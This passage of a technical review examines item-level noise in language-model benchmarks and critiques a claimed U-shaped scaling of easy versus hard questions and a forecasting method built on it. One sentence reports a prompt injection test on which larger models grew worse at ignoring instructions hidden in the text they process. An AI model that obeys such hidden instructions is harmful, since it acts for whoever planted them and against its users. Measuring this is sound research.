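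Ordinary text prediction varies much less between seeds. The training loss in these experiments formed a single cluster. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared models' log-probabilities for words in natural sentences. From the 80th training step on, these log-probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93 across six seeds and three architectures.

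The runs may still have had different skills. Michaelov and colleagues found that a word's frequency, the frequency of the short phrases it completes and its similarity to the context explain up to 98% of the variance in these predictions. Two models can agree closely on which words are likely in general and still differ on a skill that few words require.

### From tokens to benchmark items

Loss on a token can fall by any amount, but a single graded answer to a benchmark question is either right or wrong. Researchers therefore need the model's pass rate over repeated attempts, or the probability it assigns to the correct choice, to see whether it learned the question gradually.

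Whether a model learns a question suddenly or gradually depends largely on how the question combines skills. Wang and colleagues suggest that a token becomes easy to predict once the model has learned the last of the patterns it requires. If benchmark questions work the same way, a question that requires five skills will become solvable when the model learns the fifth, even if it learned the other four much earlier. Michaud and colleagues instead suppose that each skill improves performance separately, which would make progress on the same question gradual. Both accounts are probably right for some questions. A model fails a long calculation if it gets any step wrong, but it becomes more likely to answer a multiple-choice history question correctly with each option it learns to rule out.

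The arithmetic experiment by Wang and colleagues comes close to testing single questions, because each expression has one answer token and the loss covers only that token. There are 23 possible answers, so guessing gives a loss of about 3.1. In the trajectories they plot, the loss typically starts near a common high level and then drops close to zero within a limited part of the run. This is good evidence of sudden learning on single questions, but the model was small and trained only on that kind of question.

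In the same experiment, the researchers trained a second model with more short expressions and fewer long ones, and it learned the test expressions in a similar order. Of 10,000 test expressions, 5,955 had a learning time within the observed range in both runs, and the correlation between their positions in the two learning orders was 0.87. The order was least consistent among the expressions learned last, which are the ones a forecaster would most like to predict.

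*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) tracked accuracy on BLiMP, an established benchmark, through the first 2,000 steps of training. BLiMP consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The researchers divided the pairs by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text.

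On five types of grammar, models with 60 million parameters reached 80% accuracy sooner on pairs with familiar phrases than on the others. The delay was longer than random divisions of the same pairs would usually produce. This suggests that the timing of learning depends partly on the exact wording of the training text, as well as on the difficulty of the rule. But the curves are averages over groups of pairs, so they can't show whether the models learned each pair suddenly. Muckatira and colleagues also left out types of grammar that the models learned too early or not well enough in the 2,000 training steps.

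There is good evidence that models learn some tokens and some artificial problems suddenly, but these experiments don't establish how common this is among ordinary benchmark items. A direct test would measure the pass rate on each item at many training steps and model sizes, with several seeds at each size. Suppose the average pass rate on an item rises from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9 over three sizes. If every seed gives about those values, the item becomes solvable gradually. If each seed gives either nearly 0 or nearly 1, the average rises because a larger share of runs learn the item. The measurements would need to be precise enough to distinguish a pass rate of 0.5 from one near 0 or 1.

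## How noisy are the results on a single question?

A model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Its result may also change if someone rewords the question, reorders the options, tests a slightly earlier training checkpoint, or retrains the model with a different random seed. A forecaster who plots an item curve has to separate these changes from the effect of scale.

### Repeated answers to the same question

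Language models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities they assign, so their answers vary. If an item's true pass rate is p and a researcher draws m independent answers, the measured pass rate has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of

√(p(1 − p) / m)

If a model has a pass rate of 0.1 on a question, an estimate of that rate from 100 samples has a standard error of 0.03. If a larger model has a pass rate of 0.15 on the same question, the estimated difference with 100 samples per model has a standard error of about 0.047, nearly as large as the 0.05 improvement. A researcher would need about 350 samples per model to make the improvement twice its standard error.

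If all 100 answers are wrong, the true pass rate could still be about 3%, because a model with that rate fails 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. Ruling out a pass rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 failures in a row.

Most benchmark results come from one answer per question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of such results into two parts:

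total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and prediction variance comes from differences between a model's answers to the same question. Separating the two requires repeated answers to each question, as does distinguishing sharp items from gradual ones.

Averaging repeated answers removes prediction variance, which can make small differences between models detectable. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. When Wang compares only the overall scores of two models that each score about 50% on it, the scores must differ by about 11 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant. Comparing typical models problem by problem and averaging over repeated answers reduces this to 2 to 4 points.

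*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports 20 evaluation runs for each of nine models on three mathematics benchmarks. The standard deviation between runs was 5 to 15 percentage points and was highest on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. If the answers within a run were independent, the standard deviation on 30 problems would be at most 9.1 points, so either the highest figures measure something else, such as the range, or the answers were not independent.

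Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that errors on different questions were correlated when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt, but found no detectable correlation when the model answered each question independently.

### Wording and option order

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example from ARC Easy, the easier counterpart of ARC Challenge. Asked what type of energy a radiator gives off, Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini model correctly chose heat when it was option A. When heat was option B, C or D, the model still chose A. It gave heat probabilities of 44%, 44% and 32% in those three orders.

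Such flips are common in some models. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) reports a flip rate of about 55% for a Llama model when it answered directly and 53% when it reasoned first. Qwen had the next highest rate, followed by the GPT and Claude models. Flip rates were generally lower on ARC than on MMLU.

Models also tend to be less accurate on questions where their answer changes when the options are reordered. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of models specialised in choosing between listed options, reports that the base model averaged 41.6% accuracy on the 245 questions where its answer changed and 78.6% on the rest. Part of this gap is inevitable, because a model that changes its answer must be wrong in at least one order. Testing only a few orders also misses many unstable questions. Among questions with 12 options, testing two random orders identified 48% of those that were unstable across the six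 orders used in the study, and testing four identified 82%.

*The Wording Effect* (2026) tests wording in a similar way. One language model rewrites each problem, another checks that the correct answer hasn't changed, and the researchers see whether the tested model's result flips. Some rewordings turn a right answer into a wrong one, while others do the reverse. These flips partly cancel in a benchmark average, but not on a single question.

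A model can switch between right and wrong answers when researchers reword a question, even if the wording has no effect. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time under every wording has only a 53% chance of getting the original and five rewordings all right when it answers them once each. Unless the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, researchers need several answers per wording to separate the effect of wording from sampling noise.

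### Neighbouring checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes questions on which a model's answers switch back and forth between right and wrong across checkpoints. This happened during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages of training, even as the overall score improved.

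Average accuracy varies less than the result on a single question. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with about 1 billion parameters. On a test of roughly 1,165 questions, that is a net change of about 20 questions. Many more could have switched between right and wrong, because gains and losses cancel in the average.

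### Random seeds of whole training runs

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, varying only their starting parameters. The standard deviation of the models' scores was 0.21 percentage points on HellaSwag (a test of choosing the right ending for a short text), 0.57 on MMLU, 0.80 on ARC Challenge, 1.11 on HumanEval and 2.15 on a version of COPA with only 100 questions.

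*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the score on each item varied between training seeds. It used eight training runs of a 410-million-parameter model from *PolyPythias* (2025), which repeated the training of Pythia models with different seeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.078 for the median item and 0.215 at the 90th percentile. These figures are hard to interpret exactly because the main text describes the scores as probabilities, while an appendix describes them as right-or-wrong grades. The figures also exclude items with very high or very low scores, which would probably vary less.

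HellaSwag had the noisiest items, with a median noise of 0.261, compared with 0.071 for MMLU. Scores near 50% have more room to vary, but HellaSwag still had about three times as much noise as MMLU after Haupt and colleagues corrected for this. They suggest that the cause is HellaSwag's wrong endings, which the benchmark's creators selected because weak models rated them as plausible. A small change in the tested model's probabilities can then make a wrong ending the most probable one.

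Yet HellaSwag had the steadiest average in Madaan and colleagues' experiment. A benchmark's average can be steady even when its individual items vary a lot. If 10,042 items each have a standard deviation of 0.261 and vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of 0.26 percentage points, close to the 0.21 that Madaan and colleagues measured on much larger models.

On MMLU, the noise did not average out in this way. If the seed affected each question independently, the standard deviation of the average could be at most 0.37 points, but it was 0.57, so scores on many questions must have shifted together. The models were still scoring close to chance, so a likely reason is that models trained with different seeds favoured different answer letters, which would change their results on thousands of questions at once. When Madaan and colleagues had the models score the text of each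 option instead of its letter, the standard deviation fell to 0.22.

Earlier work on smaller models also found that average scores were stable while results on individual items varied. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021), models trained with different seeds were consistently right or consistently wrong on most items, but inconsistent on a sizeable fraction. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports that pairs of fine-tuned models agreed on more than 90% of test examples in most tasks. Agreement was only 1 to 2 percentage points lower when the models also had different pre-training seeds.

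### When does noise spoil a forecast?

Noise does the most harm when the differences a researcher wants to detect are small. Heineman and colleagues therefore compare two quantities for each benchmark:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation of recent scores / mean of recent scores

The signal comes from different models trained with similar amounts of compute, and the noise comes from the last few checkpoints of a single run. For models with about 1.5 billion parameters, ARC Challenge had a signal of 0.193 and a noise of 0.021, while HellaSwag had a signal of 0.180 and a noise of 0.005. Their signal-to-noise ratios, calculated from the unrounded values, were about 9 and 40.

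Measuring signal as the spread between models avoids a weakness in Madaan and colleagues' ratio, which divides the mean score by the standard deviation between seeds. That ratio can be high even when models consistently score near chance. For the probability of the correct choice on MMLU, it was 348, although the mean probability was 0.2511, almost exactly the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options.

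Heineman and colleagues used 465 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, and 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code. They measured checkpoint noise, the variation in scores between checkpoints of one training run, because it requires no extra runs. To check this choice, they trained ten models with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise correlated with the noise from starting parameters (R² = 0.82) and from data order (R² = 0.86). Checkpoint noise is a good guide to which benchmarks are unstable, though it doesn't directly measure the noise from starting parameters.

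They then tested two kinds of forecast. For ranking recipes, they used models from *DataDecide* (2025), which were trained on 25 different bodies of text, and checked how often small models ranked a pair of recipes in the same order as 1-billion-parameter models did. Across benchmarks, this share correlated with the signal-to-noise ratio at 0.79, but only weakly with signal or noise alone.

Heineman and colleagues fitted curves to the scores of models with 190 million to 3.2 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. Across benchmarks, the relative error had a correlation of 0.65 with the noise in the large model's last 30 checkpoints, so noise explains less than half of the variation in error. They suggest that the large model's noise limits how accurate a forecast can reliably be, and that an error below that limit is partly luck. Neither of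 their experiments tested whether lower noise helps to predict an emergence threshold.

They tried three remedies:

- Averaging scores over several checkpoints raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of all 30 tasks. It reduced the error of score forecasts on 20 of the 30 tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the error fell from 7.5% to 3.9%, but on HumanEval it rose from 7.7% to 8.9%.
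- Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios improved ranking by 2.6 points. But a forecast for those 16 subjects is not a forecast for all 57.
- Scoring the probability of the correct answer, measured in bits per byte of text, improved ranking on 90% of benchmarks and reduced forecast error on 73%. On Minerva MATH, small models went from ranking 51% of pairs correctly, about as good as tossing a coin, to 90%. The forecasts, however, were of the new score, not of accuracy.

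A larger set of questions did not always give less noisy scores. AutoBencher, a set of more than 30,000 questions written by a language model, had noisier scores than a random sample of 300 questions from ARC Easy.

Results for item response theory, which estimates question difficulty and model ability together, are mixed. Madaan and colleagues found it did little to reduce noise. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) used it to choose questions suited to each checkpoint's estimated ability, which reduced fluctuations between checkpoints on all six benchmarks tested. When the researchers chose questions at random but still used item response theory to estimate ability, fluctuations increased on three of the six. The benefit therefore seems to come largely from choosing suitable questions.

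### Why more samples can't remove every kind of noise

Drawing more answers from a model gives a better estimate of that model's pass rate. It gives no information about what the pass rate would have been with another seed. Let v be the variance of an item's pass rate between training runs, r the number of runs and m the number of answers from each. The standard error of the average pass rate is

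√( v / r + (p(1 − p) − v) / (r × m) )

Sampling more answers per run reduces only the second term. The table assumes an average pass rate of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs.

| Training runs | Answers per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.08 |

A hundred answers from ten runs are far more informative than a thousand from one run, but training ten models takes much more compute than sampling from one. Averaging over checkpoints takes less compute and reduces the noise between them, but it doesn't reduce the noise between seeds, because all the checkpoints share one seed. Even a perfect estimate of the average item curve leaves some uncertainty about the next large model, because that model will also be a single run.

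### Larger groups are steadier but more mixed

Averaging over a group of items also reduces noise. If each item has a 50% pass rate and is answered once, the standard error of the group mean is 0.16 for 10 items and 0.05 for 100. But a larger group usually covers a wider range of difficulties, which flattens the group's accuracy curve and hides when particular items become solvable.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 sharp items with widely spread difficulties (s = 0.14 and σ = 0.48, the same invented values as before). A researcher who knows every item's true difficulty sorts them by difficulty into equal groups. The table gives the width, in units of log10 compute, of the curve for a group next to the middle of the range.

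| Items per group | Largest standard error, one answer per item | Width of the group's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

In this example, results for groups of 100 are much less noisy than for groups of 10, and the items within each group are almost as similar in difficulty. The easiest 100 items vary more, with a width of about 0.24, because difficulties are more spread out in the tails, which is a drawback for early warning because it depends on the easiest items. In practice, researchers must also estimate the difficulties, and noise puts some items in the wrong group. Using the same results to form the groups and to measure them also introduces a bias. Methods that cluster items by their curves smooth the results first, for much the same reason.

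Any noise that the items share also remains in the group average. Suppose each item has a pass rate of 50%, and the results on any two items have a correlation of 0.05 because they share a prompt or a seed. The standard error of the average is then 0.19 for 10 items, 0.12 for 100 and 0.11 for 1,000, and adding more items cannot bring it below 0.11.

Sampling each question repeatedly allows smaller groups of questions, but only up to a point. For a group of ten questions, going from one to 100 independent answers per question reduces the sampling error of the group mean from 0.16 to 0.016. But if each question's pass rate also varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, independently of the other questions, the total standard error is still about 0.065.

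## Do easy and hard questions scale in opposite directions?

A benchmark average can stay flat while larger models do better on some questions and worse on others. Wu and Lo argue that this happens on several benchmarks. They report that as training compute grows, scores on easy questions rise, fall and rise again, while scores on hard questions fall and then rise. Below the emergence threshold, the two trends offset each other. If they are right, a forecaster could see scores change within the easy and hard groups while the average is still flat. But Wu and Lo used the same models to sort the questions and to draw the curves below the threshold, and that procedure can produce similar curves even from models that guess at random.

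### Sorting questions by how small models score

Wu and Lo ran 56 openly available models from 19 families, including Pythia, OPT, BLOOM, Llama and Qwen. The smallest took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train and the largest roughly 10²⁴. The newest date from early 2024. They scored each model on each question with

score = −(1 − p)²

where p is the probability of the correct choice, rescaled so that the probabilities of the listed options add up to 1. They call this the target-conditioned Brier score. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is −1. Unlike the ordinary Brier score, this version uses only the right option. A model that gives each of four options 0.25 scores −0.5625.

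Across models, the score follows accuracy closely, with correlations of 0.99 on MMLU, 1.00 on a set of arithmetic problems and 0.88 on Persian-QA.

Wu and Lo rated each question's difficulty by its average score over all the models below the emergence threshold, with a lower average meaning a harder question. They put the threshold at about 3 × 10²² FLOP for MMLU, 6 × 10²² for arithmetic and 2 × 10²³ for Persian-QA. They then divided MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest, and plotted each group's mean score against the logarithm of compute.

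This measure of difficulty has little to do with how hard people find a question. The hardest tenth of MMLU includes a question about whether it is wrong to play tic-tac-toe while one's parents sleep. The easiest tenth includes one about which food comes from cacao seeds, but also one that requires adding two long polynomials.

### How the two trends cancel

At the smallest scales, scores on easy questions rise with model size while scores on hard questions fall. Both trends then reverse. The average score starts to climb when scores on easy questions begin rising again, because both groups are then improving.

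The appendix illustrates the first two stages with the probabilities that three Pythia models assigned to each option on twelve MMLU questions, six from the easiest tenth and six from the hardest. Applying the formula to those probabilities gives the following averages.

| Questions | 70 million parameters | 160 million | About 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six easy | −0.53 | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| Six hard | −0.57 | −0.86 | −0.67 |
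| All twelve | −0.55 | −0.53 | −0.59 |

The two groups move far in opposite directions, while the overall average stays near −0.56, the score of a model that gives every option the same probability. Wu and Lo picked these questions as clear illustrations, so most questions probably move less. Even among these, one hard question doesn't fit the pattern. It asks how many units a company should budget to produce, and the probability of the correct answer, 33,000, falls at both steps.

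The cancellation itself doesn't support the theory, because any gains and losses must cancel when an average stays flat. A theory needs to explain why performance on easy questions rises and then falls while performance on hard questions does the reverse.

Wu and Lo report opposite trends for easy and hard questions on six datasets: MMLU, arithmetic, Persian-QA and three BIG-Bench tasks (Hindu knowledge, conceptual combinations and analogical similarity). In the appendix, they write that the easy questions in Hindu knowledge and conceptual combinations have the U shape and the hard ones have the inverted U. This is probably a slip, because they write in the next sentence that analogical similarity "also" has the U shape on hard questions.

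Analogical similarity is a weaker case. The U shape on its hard questions is very mild. The second and third easiest groups start to recover well below the emergence threshold, but the easiest group doesn't recover before it. So the turn in the easy questions doesn't mark the threshold in the same way on every dataset.

### Distractors and double descent

Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions contain distractors, wrong options that look right to a model with partial knowledge. One of their examples is a question about where heat doesn't flow from. A very small model guesses. A somewhat larger one has learned that heat flows from hot to cold, but it overlooks the "doesn't" and prefers a wrong option. An even larger model takes the negation into account, and its score recovers.

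Earlier research on inverse scaling, where larger models do worse, proposed the same mechanism. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) analyses tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that asked for examples of inverse scaling. One task negates ordinary questions, for instance by asking what a beagle is not a type of. A model that ignores the "not" answers an easier question, and its score falls as it gets better at that question. The decline should end once models are large enough to process the negation.

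*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on eleven of the contest's tasks, and on six of them performance fell and then recovered as models grew. It also tries to divide each task into a distractor task and a true task, but calls this division speculative. When the researchers put one worked example in the prompt, scaling became U-shaped or flat on every task that had shown inverse scaling. The size at which a model overcomes a distractor can therefore depend on the prompt as well as on the model.

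These results make distractors a plausible cause of the U shape, but the contest selected tasks on which larger models did worse, and nobody selected MMLU's questions that way. The six printed hard questions give this explanation mixed support. Three contain an obvious trap: an "except", a "none of these" and an "A and B only". The "A and B only" question asks which features all fresh impact craters have, and Pythia-160m, the 160-million-parameter model, gave a probability of 0.82 to ejecta, which is true but incomplete. But one of the easy questions also has a combined answer, "I and II only", and the same model gave that correct option a probability of 0.51.

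A forecaster also can't assume that a falling score will recover. *Inverse Scaling* reports that performance on a prompt injection test first improved with model size, then worsened. The test requires a model to ignore an instruction hidden in the text it is processing.

Distractors can also hurt performance without any change in the model. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) had reasoning models answer each question five times and sorted the answers by length. When the prompt contained distracting material, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy on all four benchmarks. Without that material, it went with lower accuracy on two and higher accuracy on the other two. These results are about reasoning length, and training compute may work differently. Longer reasoning may also go with lower accuracy because a model writes more on attempts that have already gone wrong.

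For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent. In some machine learning experiments, the error on new data falls as models get larger, rises around the size where they are just large enough to memorise their training data, then falls again. This means scores rise, fall and rise again.

The comparison with double descent is loose. Pythia-160m had about 1,900 training tokens per parameter, far too many for it to memorise. Double descent also describes test error in general, so it doesn't explain why easy questions would follow this course while hard questions follow the opposite one. Distractors are the better supported of the two explanations.

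### Benchmarks and scores without the pattern

Wu and Lo found no opposite trends on three tasks where accuracy improves steadily with scale: ARC, HellaSwag and abstract narrative understanding, a BIG-Bench task. Accuracy rose steadily on most groups of questions, but it was flat on the easiest and hardest groups in ARC and HellaSwag. They suggest that models learn this kind of question gradually and don't forget it. Easy and hard questions therefore don't always scale in opposite directions, and so far they have done so only on tasks where small models do little better than guess.

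The pattern also depends on the score. When Wu and Lo used accuracy both to sort the questions and to plot the groups, accuracy on the easiest group still rose, fell and rose again. On the hard groups it dropped and then mostly stayed flat, and on the hardest it was close to zero. They rightly argue that accuracy can't show a model gradually overcoming a distractor. But this means the recovery on hard questions consists largely of changes in probability that don't alter any answers.

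Rescaling matters even more. Without it, Wu and Lo found no inverse scaling at any level of compute on arithmetic or Persian-QA. Suppose a small model gives each of four options a probability of 2.5 in a million. After the four probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, each is 0.25 and the model scores −0.56. If a larger model gives the right option 10 in a million and the wrong ones a total of 90 in a million, the probability of the right answer has quadrupled, but its rescaled probability has fallen to 0.10 and the score to −0.81. Without rescaling, both models score almost exactly −1.

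Wu and Lo defend rescaling because the unscaled score can't distinguish a model that is guessing from one misled by a distractor. The unscaled score also correlates less strongly with accuracy (0.96 on MMLU, 0.93 on arithmetic and only 0.60 on Persian-QA). These are good reasons to use the rescaled score, but on arithmetic and Persian-QA, a fall in the rescaled score need not mean that the right answer has become less likely in absolute terms.

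A preliminary test on word unscrambling gave a different result again. In this task, the model has to write out a word from its jumbled letters rather than choose from listed options. Wu and Lo first counted the token edits needed to correct each answer, but this barely separated easy questions from hard ones. They then used a similarity score based on a text-encoding model, which gives zero if the answer contains a character that isn't in the target word. Scores for the easy, medium and hard groups all rose, fell and rose again with scale, rather than moving in opposite directions. The similarity score was also a poor indicator of whether the model got the word exactly right.

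At the same level of compute, the 56 models include some that specialise in code and others trained on many languages, so a bend in a group's curve could also reflect a change in the mix of model families at that point. Comparisons within Pythia avoid this problem because its developers trained every size on the same text in the same order.

### Can sorting alone produce these curves?

The objection here is a calculation from Wu and Lo's definitions and printed examples, not a published critique. Wu and Lo define easy questions as those on which the models below the threshold scored well. Some of those high scores will reflect luck. That luck also raises the charted scores of the models used to sort the questions, but not those of other models. Statisticians call the resulting change regression to the mean.

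Suppose three models of increasing size answer a set of four-option questions, and each model independently picks an option at random on every question. The small and large models give their pick a probability of 0.4 and each other option 0.2. The medium model gives its pick 0.7 and each other option 0.1. A researcher sorts the questions by their mean score over the three models and plots the easiest and hardest quarters.

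| Questions | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | −0.57 | −0.09 | −0.57 |
| Hardest quarter | −0.64 | −0.81 | −0.64 |
| All | −0.57 | −0.63 | −0.57 |

Scores on the questions ranked easy follow an inverted U and scores on those ranked hard follow a U, even though all the questions are equally difficult. The medium model's scores vary most, so they have the most influence on the sorting, and the quarter ranked easiest is exactly the set of questions that model guessed correctly. A fourth model as confident as the large one, but left out of the sorting, would score −0.57 on every group.

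The general rule is that a model's scores separate the groups more widely the more closely they follow the average used for sorting. Let s̄ be an item's mean score over the sorting models, and take a group whose mean s̄ is higher than that of all items by d. To a first approximation, model j scores higher on that group than on all items by

d × Cov(sⱼ, s̄) / Var(s̄)

where sⱼ is its score on an item, Cov is the covariance and Var the variance. This fraction averages 1 over the sorting models. It is above 1 for models that are unusually confident or that share their preferences with many others, and about 0 for a new model whose guesses are unrelated to theirs.

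Changes in confidence could thus produce both curves if confidence rises and then falls with scale, as it does in the printed examples. Over the twelve questions, the most probable option had an average probability of 0.44 for the smallest Pythia model, 0.57 for Pythia-160m and 0.33 for the model with about 1 billion parameters. The largest of the three spread its probability almost evenly and never gave any option more than 0.37. Its lower scores on the easy questions may therefore reflect the loss of a preference that happened to favor the right answer, rather than a loss of knowledge. Twelve hand-picked questions can't establish how confidence changes across all 56 models, but Wu and Lo could calculate that from the data they already have.

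A model that is guessing also scores higher on average when it becomes less confident. If the probability of the correct choice averages 0.25 and has variance v across questions, the mean score is −(0.5625 + v). Uniform guessing, which gives every choice a probability of 0.25, scores −0.5625, while the medium model in the example scores −0.63. In the printed examples, the score on hard questions rises from −0.86 to −0.67, which is still worse than uniform guessing. This may show only that the larger model was less sure of its wrong answers. A hard group that scored above −0.56 while the average was still flat would be much better evidence of learning, since neither selection nor lower confidence could raise its score that far.

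Numerical rounding may have exaggerated the confidence of the smallest models. A language model computes a raw score for each option, and the ratio of two options' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their scores. For the smallest Pythia model, all the printed probabilities match whole-number differences. For example, 0.48 and 0.17 differ by a factor of about e, which corresponds to a difference of 1. For Pythia-160m, the differences are all multiples of 0.5. Unrounded scores would hardly ever produce these patterns. Wu and Lo ran the models at 16-bit precision, a format that can't represent fractions between 1,024 and 2,048 and has steps of 0.5 between 512 and 1,024. If the raw scores were that large, a model with almost no preference could appear to give one option 0.48 and the other three 0.17 each. Running the two models again at 32-bit precision would show how much rounding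 affected their confidence.

Shared preferences for an answer letter can have a similar effect. On a question about Social Security in 1935 that Wu and Lo use as an example, small models favour option A. When A is the right answer, this preference raises the score just as knowledge would. Suppose every small model gives A a probability of 0.4 and the other letters 0.2 each. Questions whose answer is A then score −0.36 and look easy, while the rest score −0.64 and look hard. A larger model with no preference and no more knowledge scores −0.56 on both, so scores fall on the easy questions and rise on the hard ones. In the printed examples, though, the option Pythia-160m rates most likely varies over all four letters, so a fixed preference can't be the whole explanation.

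Sorting can also push accuracy on the hardest questions below chance. If eight models guess independently among four options, all eight will be wrong on 10% of the questions, so accuracy on the hardest tenth will be zero. With 30 such models, it would be about 12%. The near-zero accuracy that Wu and Lo report therefore suggests that many models chose the same wrong answers. Either distractors or a shared preference for certain answer letters would cause this.

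The accuracy results count against the simplest version of the objection. Accuracy ignores confidence, so models of different sizes that guessed independently would all show the same gap between easy and hard questions, with no inverted U. But accuracy on the easiest groups did follow an inverted U. Sorting alone could produce this only if mid-sized models agreed with the others more often than the smallest and largest models do. That is possible, since related models share training data and tendencies, but it is a further assumption.

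The steady benchmarks fit both explanations. Even small models have some ability on ARC and HellaSwag, so sorting questions by their scores will pick out ones that really are easier, and luck will matter less. On tasks where every small model is guessing, the order may reflect only luck and shared preferences.

### Using separate models to sort and to plot

A researcher could test this objection simply by dividing the model families into two sets that cover a similar range of compute, using the first set to rate the difficulty of each question, and plotting the curves for the second. Swapping the sets and repeating the test would check whether the result depends on the split. If easy and hard questions scale in opposite directions, the second set should still show an inverted U for easy questions and a U for hard ones. If the pattern came from chance results in individual models, the curves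 for all the difficulty groups should lie close together below the threshold.

This requires no new model runs if the researchers have kept each model's score on each question. Sampling noise would be small, because scores lie between −1 and 0. A group of 1,404 questions therefore has a standard error of at most 0.013 if the scores are independent, much less than the changes in the printed examples. Sorting the questions with fewer models would make the difficulty ratings less accurate and bring the groups closer together even if the pattern were real, so the decisive evidence would be the shape of the curves rather than the distance between them.

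Splitting the models by family doesn't remove preferences that all families share. If all the models tend to favour option A, questions whose correct answer is A will look easy in both sets. The researcher would also need to sort the questions by difficulty with the options in one order, then plot them with the options in another. This requires new runs, but Wu and Lo report that testing all the models on one task took between several hours and several days on two graphics processors.

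Researchers could also measure a question's difficulty by how people score on it instead of how models do. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) uses results from a nationwide group of examinees, and reports that on the hardest questions a smaller model with more computation at answering time can beat a larger one with less. That comparison varies both model size and answering-time computation, so it doesn't test whether more training compute alone lowers scores on hard questions.

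Even a successful test would not identify the cause, because distractors that mislead every model family, or anything else the families have in common, would still affect the results after the split. But the test would show whether the curves below the threshold reflect the questions themselves or only the models used to sort them. This matters for forecasting because Wu and Lo extend those curves past the threshold to predict when accuracy will rise.

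## Can the split into easy and hard questions forecast when accuracy will rise?

Wu and Lo used their curves for easy and hard questions to build a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. They claim that it predicts both the emergence threshold and accuracy beyond it. Their tests support the claim about accuracy better than the claim about the threshold, because Wu and Lo took each threshold from the full accuracy curve before making the forecast.

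### How Slice-and-Sandwich works

The method uses only models below a cut-off in training compute.

1. Sort the questions by difficulty into three groups: easy, medium and hard.
2. Plot the mean target-conditioned Brier score of the easy group and of the hard group against the logarithm of compute. Fit a polynomial of degree 5 to the easy group and one of degree 2, a quadratic, to the hard group.
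3. Extend both curves past the cut-off and take their mean.
4. Convert this mean score to accuracy with a straight-line formula.
5. Move the whole forecast up or down by a constant.

Suppose the extended curves give a larger model scores of −0.30 on easy questions and −0.60 on hard ones, with a mean of −0.45. If the formula is accuracy = 1 + 1.33 × score, the forecast is 40%, and shifting it up two percentage points makes it 42%.

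The method fits curves to the easy and hard groups but not to the medium group. If the groups are the same size, the mean of the easy and hard scores equals the benchmark's mean only when the medium score is exactly halfway between them. A constant shift can correct a fixed gap between the two means, but not one that changes with scale. If the medium score rises by 0.15 more than the midpoint of the other two, the forecast of the benchmark's mean will be 0.05 too low.

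The conversion to accuracy has a similar weakness. Suppose a model scores −0.40 on four-option questions. If it puts all its probability on the correct option for some questions and spreads it evenly across the options for the rest, it gets 47% right. If it puts all its probability on one option for every question, it gets 60% right with the same score. The straight line therefore works only if larger models keep roughly the same relation between confidence and accuracy. That relation is hard to estimate from models below the threshold, since their accuracy hardly varies.

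### The tests against a sigmoid

Wu and Lo tested the method on MMLU, arithmetic and Persian-QA, with cut-offs at the emergence thresholds they had identified for those tasks (10^22.5, 10^22.8 and 10^23.3 FLOP). They say their forecasts follow the later rise more closely than a sigmoid, the usual aggregate fit. The comparison is mainly visual, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement is or whether it exceeds the differences between model families.

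The sigmoid is also a weak baseline, because fitting it to flat data can hardly show where accuracy will rise. Almost any method that predicts a rise will look better than the sigmoid on a task where accuracy does rise.

They also tried analogical similarity, the BIG-Bench task on which the hard questions have only a very mild U shape. This case is harder because the quadratic has little curvature to extend, but accuracy on the task still eventually improves.

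The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* calls Wu and Lo's work a "compelling counterpoint" to other accounts of emergence and reproduces their MMLU chart. The survey summarizes the original results, and no independent replication appears to have been published by October 2026, although Wu and Lo have released their code.

### What does splitting the questions add to the fit?

The method differs from a sigmoid fit in the score it uses, the shape of its curve and its grouping of questions, so a better forecast could come from any of these. But the algebra of polynomial fitting shows that little of the improvement can come from the grouping.

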